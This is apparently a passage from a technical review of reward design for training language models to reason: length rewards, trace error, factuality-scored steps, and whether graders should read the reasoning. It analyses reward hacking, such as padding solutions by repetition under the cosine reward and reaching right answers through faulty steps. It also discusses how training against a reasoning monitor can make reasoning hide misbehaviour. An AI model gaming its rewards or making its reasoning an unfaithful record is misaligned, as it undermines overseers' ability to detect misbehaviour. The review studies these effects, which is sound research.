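Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved or improved, because the average over the four tests rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The whole rise came from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on each mathematics test, and a 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Cutting the text by more than half may still be worth a loss of about 2 points. The short solutions also did better when the model always chose its most probable token, and accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 70% to 81%.

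Fatemi and colleagues also report that right solutions are usually much shorter than wrong ones. On the MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. Hard problems lead to both long solutions and mistakes, so this difference doesn't show that brevity makes a model more accurate.

GRPO can also shorten solutions too much. When Fatemi and colleagues used it to train a model on four unsolvable problems, all the advantages were zero and only the KL penalty remained. The model soon wrote fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short texts incur less of that penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar collapse from a different cause. With ordinary GRPO, a model learned to answer questions about recordings with almost no reasoning, since short answers were enough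 to earn the final-answer reward. The paper's own method also rewards reasoning that meets a rubric and penalizes length. Without the length penalty, solutions grew longer until training became unstable.

### Paying for length directly

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, taught Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate long solutions, then trained them with PPO. They first used a reward of 1 for a right answer and nothing else. Both models' solutions grew until many reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens before giving an answer, which lowered training accuracy. The runs used λ = 1, where Fatemi and colleagues expect any bias to favour short solutions, so the growth needs another explanation. The training software was one of the five programs that Liu and colleagues found to divide by length, and the bias from that division may have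 contributed.

Yeo and colleagues replaced this reward with one that depends on length, called the cosine reward. For a solution of L tokens and a limit of M,

reward = end + ½ × (start − end) × (1 + cos(πL/M))

where *start* and *end* are the rewards at zero length and just below the limit. For a right answer they are +2 and +1, and for a wrong one −10 and 0. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two ends.) A solution that reaches the limit gets −10.

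| Length as a share of the limit | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost zero | +2 | −10 |
| One quarter | +1.85 | −8.54 |
| One half | +1.50 | −5 |
| Three quarters | +1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just below the limit | +1 | 0 |

The reward schedule is meant to make a model answer quickly when it can and think longer when it is likely to be wrong. It kept length and accuracy more stable during training than the plain reward did. When Yeo and colleagues reversed the schedule for right answers, so that longer ones earned more, length increased sharply.

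The reward also encourages padding on most problems. As a solution grows toward the length limit, the reward for a wrong answer rises ten times as fast as the reward for a right answer falls. If the model has a chance q of being right and more text won't change that chance, writing more raises the expected reward whenever 10 × (1 − q) > q, or when q is below 10/11, about 91%. At q = 0.25, padding a solution from a quarter of the limit to half of it raises the expected reward from −5.9 to −3.4.

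Yeo and colleagues saw this happen. With enough training, the model lengthened its solutions to hard problems by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. To discourage repetition, they gave a step reward of −0.05 to each token in a repeated sequence of 40 tokens. This worked best when they discounted the penalty, so that it fell mainly on the repetition and not on everything before it.

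Unlike the repetition penalty, the final-answer reward worked better without discounting. With the repetition penalty discounted by 0.99 per token and the answer reward not discounted, accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 50.4% before reinforcement learning to 57.8%. Discounting the answer reward by 0.99 as well lowered accuracy to 47.9%. At that rate, a token 1,000 places before the end gets only 0.004% of the reward, and the model learned to abandon approaches too quickly.

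*Gazal-R1* (2025) uses the cosine reward to train a model for medical questions. The model's solutions gradually got longer, which the paper takes as a sign of more thorough reasoning. They may also have got longer because, as calculated above, a model that is often wrong can get a higher reward by writing more, even if the extra text doesn't help.

Most other designs only discourage length. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) sorts them into penalties on length, penalties that also depend on the problem's difficulty, penalties for missing a target length, and limits that change during training or with difficulty. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) rewards brevity only when the answer is correct, and compares each solution's length with those of the shortest and longest correct solutions to the same problem.

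This kind of reward finally separates A from D in the pens example. Suppose length is counted in lines and, among solutions with the right answer, the shortest get a bonus of 0.1 and the longest gets none. A and C then get a reward of 1.1, D gets 1.0 and B gets 0. After group normalisation, A and C have advantages of +0.65, D has +0.43 and B has −1.73. Padding now lowers D's reward, but getting the right answer still matters much more. The bonus doesn't separate C from A, because C's two wrong lines are as short as A's two sound ones.

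If B is missing from the group, the three correct solutions differ only in their bonuses. A and C get advantages of +0.71 and D gets −1.41, so training strongly discourages a sound solution for being three lines too long. *EFRame* (2025) warns about this effect and about the opposite one, where every answer is wrong and the shortest gets a positive advantage. Rewarding only correct answers prevents the opposite effect.

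A developer may want the push against length on easy problems. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) uses its length reward only on problems that the model usually or always solves. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise adjusts its length reward to the number of right answers in the group. It also gives −1 to a solution that exceeds the length limit and 0 to one with an ordinary mistake.

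### How often right answers come from wrong steps

Neither these length rewards nor a final-answer reward checks the reasoning. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues measured the *trace error*, the share of right answers whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. Solution C would count toward this share. Each model wrote 96 solutions per GSM8K problem, and a vote or a scorer picked one. Two people checked 200 right answers from each model. In the table, the low end of each range counts a solution as faulty only if both people found a mistake, and the high end counts it if either did.

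| Training | Method of picking | Trace error (%) | Range (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 19.8 | 7.9–31.7 | 23.5 |
| Final answers only | Answer-trained scorer | 12.4 | 2.1–22.8 | 16.6 |
| Rewards from an answer-trained scorer | Same scorer | 5.5 | 2.6–8.4 | 13.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 | 4.8–18.0 | 22.3 |
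| Imitating human solutions | Answer-trained scorer | 4.4 | 0.6–8.3 | 14.8 |
| Imitation, then rewards from a step-trained scorer | Same scorer | 3.8 | 0.5–7.1 | 12.9 |

Under a majority vote, right answers came with faulty reasoning more often after final-answer training than after imitation. The ranges overlap, and the two people disagreed about almost a quarter of the solutions in the first row, so the exact rates are uncertain.

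The model in the table's third row was trained without step labels, yet its trace error was surprisingly close to that of the models trained with them. Its rewards came from a scorer trained to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. The scorer's predictions agreed better with human labels of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Final-answer labels can therefore improve soundness if a learned scorer generalizes from them. A program that only compares the answer with a reference is harder to fool, but it treats A and C the same and doesn't provide this benefit.

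These rates come from a 2022 model and problems with whole-number answers, which a faulty solution seldom reaches by chance. Multiple-choice questions would make lucky answers more common. A model trained with a final-answer reward can even learn to guess without showing any reasoning, as Tang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model did.

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) used three tests of false or invented claims to compare models before and after training for long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, on all three, including TruthfulQA (45.2% against 53.0%). Li and Ng read 200 cases where V3 was right and R1 was wrong, and attributed most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. This shows that faulty steps cause wrong answers. Because the sample included only cases that R1 got wrong, it doesn't show how often R1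 reaches a right answer through faulty steps.

Some of the other comparisons are less convincing. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where the model must pick the true answer from two candidates. Guessing would score 50%, so this score suggests that many responses contained no usable choice. The distilled models also learned by imitation, so their results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

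Li and Ng give three reasons for blaming final-answer rewards: noisy updates, the need to keep exploring, and the risk of settling on a confident mistake. In their formula, the update's variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer, so the variance is small when p is small, not extremely high as they say. It is large only relative to the square of the average update, where the ratio is (1 − p)/p, or 99 at p = 0.01. The three arguments explain why a model might fail to learn the right answer, but not why it would reach right answers through false statements.

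### Scoring the facts along with the answer

Li and Ng's method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), scores each sentence of the reasoning against evidence from Wikipedia. A checking model gives +1 if the evidence supports the sentence, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise. A solution's total reward is the average of its sentence scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right. GRPO turns these totals into advantages. FSPO then reverses the sign of the advantage wherever it conflicts with the sentence's score, so a supported sentence gets a positive advantage even in a low-reward solution, and a contradicted sentence gets a negative one even in a high-reward solution.

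Suppose a perfect checker could do this for the pens example, accepting and rejecting the same steps as before.

| Solution | Average step score | Total | Advantage | Advantage of each line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, sound | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1, +1 |
| B, slips at the end | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1, −1 |
| C, right by luck | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1, −1 |
| D, A with restatements | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 on all five |

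The method encourages B's sound product and discourages both of C's errors, while a final-answer reward does the opposite. But the method also encourages every restatement in D. In a solution with a wrong answer, a model could get positive advantages by copying sentences from the evidence. Li and Ng report that FSPO's solutions were about as long as GRPO's, so this incentive had no visible effect on length.

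They trained three models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require facts from several documents, with 8 rollouts per problem. The mathematics problems had only a final-answer reward. The table shows scores (%) before and after training. Higher is better on every test.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH (500 problems) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
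| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains are large, but ordinary reinforcement learning without FSPO would also have raised some of the scores. The mathematics gains show how much, since the sentence scores were never applied to mathematics. For a fairer comparison, Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same data with the final-answer reward alone, and with both rewards but no reversal of signs. Throughout training, FSPO scored higher than both versions on HaluEval-QA and the MATH problems. Its reasoning also had a much higher factuality score than GRPO's. This is the most direct evidence about the steps themselves, but it is weaker if the score came from the same kind of checker that supplied the reward.

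Training on more factual questions improved HaluEval-QA scores up to 2,000 questions, but 4,000 and 8,000 gave mediocre results. FSPO also doesn't fully solve confident mistakes. If a model writes the same wrong solution every time, the advantages are still zero, so FSPO has no sign to reverse.

### Whether to grade the reasoning at all

FSPO bases rewards on the content of the model's reasoning. Uesato and colleagues give the main argument for doing this. People can approve a step only if they understand it, so step-level feedback favors reasoning that people can follow. Such reasoning is useful to students, who need an explanation as well as an answer. In the longer term, rewarding only results could produce strategies that nobody understands, while readable reasoning may help people notice when a system uses deceptive or unethical means to get a good-looking result.

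Opponents also hope that people can learn something by reading the reasoning, but they point out that a grader sees only the text, not the computation that produced the answer. Rewarding the text makes the model more likely to write what the grader approves of, which may differ from how it reached its answer. The reasoning can then look better while becoming a less reliable record of that process.

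OpenAI follows this second view in its own training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning. Earlier OpenAI research found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make that reasoning a less reliable sign of misbehavior.

The two sides want different properties. Reasoning is *sound* if its steps are valid, and *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Solution A is sound but not faithful if the model retrieved the answer 31 from memory and then wrote the steps. If a model actually makes the two mistakes in Solution C, that solution is faithful but not sound. When a grader penalizes C, the model may learn to multiply correctly, or it may learn only to write more convincing steps for an answer it reaches some other way. Trace error can't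 distinguish these outcomes because it measures only soundness.

How far the objection reaches depends on what the reward responds to.

| Reward | What it responds to | Does the objection apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels, PRMs and model judges | The content of each step | Yes |
| Sentence scores, as in FSPO | Agreement between the text and the evidence | Yes |
| Length rewards | The number of tokens | Partly, since the model has a reason to leave things out |
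| Sampled continuations, as in *VinePPO* | How often right answers follow the step | Probably not |
| A scorer trained to predict those continuations | Text that the scorer associates with success | Yes, where the scorer is wrong |
| Lean checks, program tests and graded sub-answers | Work that the model submits | Not if its private reasoning stays ungraded |

The objection seems most serious when a grader judges what the reasoning reveals about the model's aims, because a human monitor most needs a record of those aims. It seems less serious for arithmetic, where a wrong result is a mistake whatever the model intended. But a general-purpose judge that reads the whole text may respond to both the aims and the arithmetic, and a developer can't easily restrict its influence to the arithmetic.

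Sampled continuations avoid the problem in a different way, because no grader reads the step. A remark that sounds good earns credit only if it makes right answers more likely. However, the method doesn't reward readability, so a step that people can't follow still earns full credit if it helps the model reach the right answer.

A final-answer reward doesn't preserve the reasoning either, although it puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to please a reader. The audio model's explanations almost disappeared when it was trained with such a reward, and Fatemi and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contains repetition, needless code and switches between languages.

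A developer can try to get some of both benefits by grading only what the model submits, as Xie and colleagues did with their models' public sub-answers. Similarly, a developer could require a full written solution and score its steps, while hiding the private reasoning from every grader. Training on the written solution can still change the private reasoning, because the same parameters produce both.
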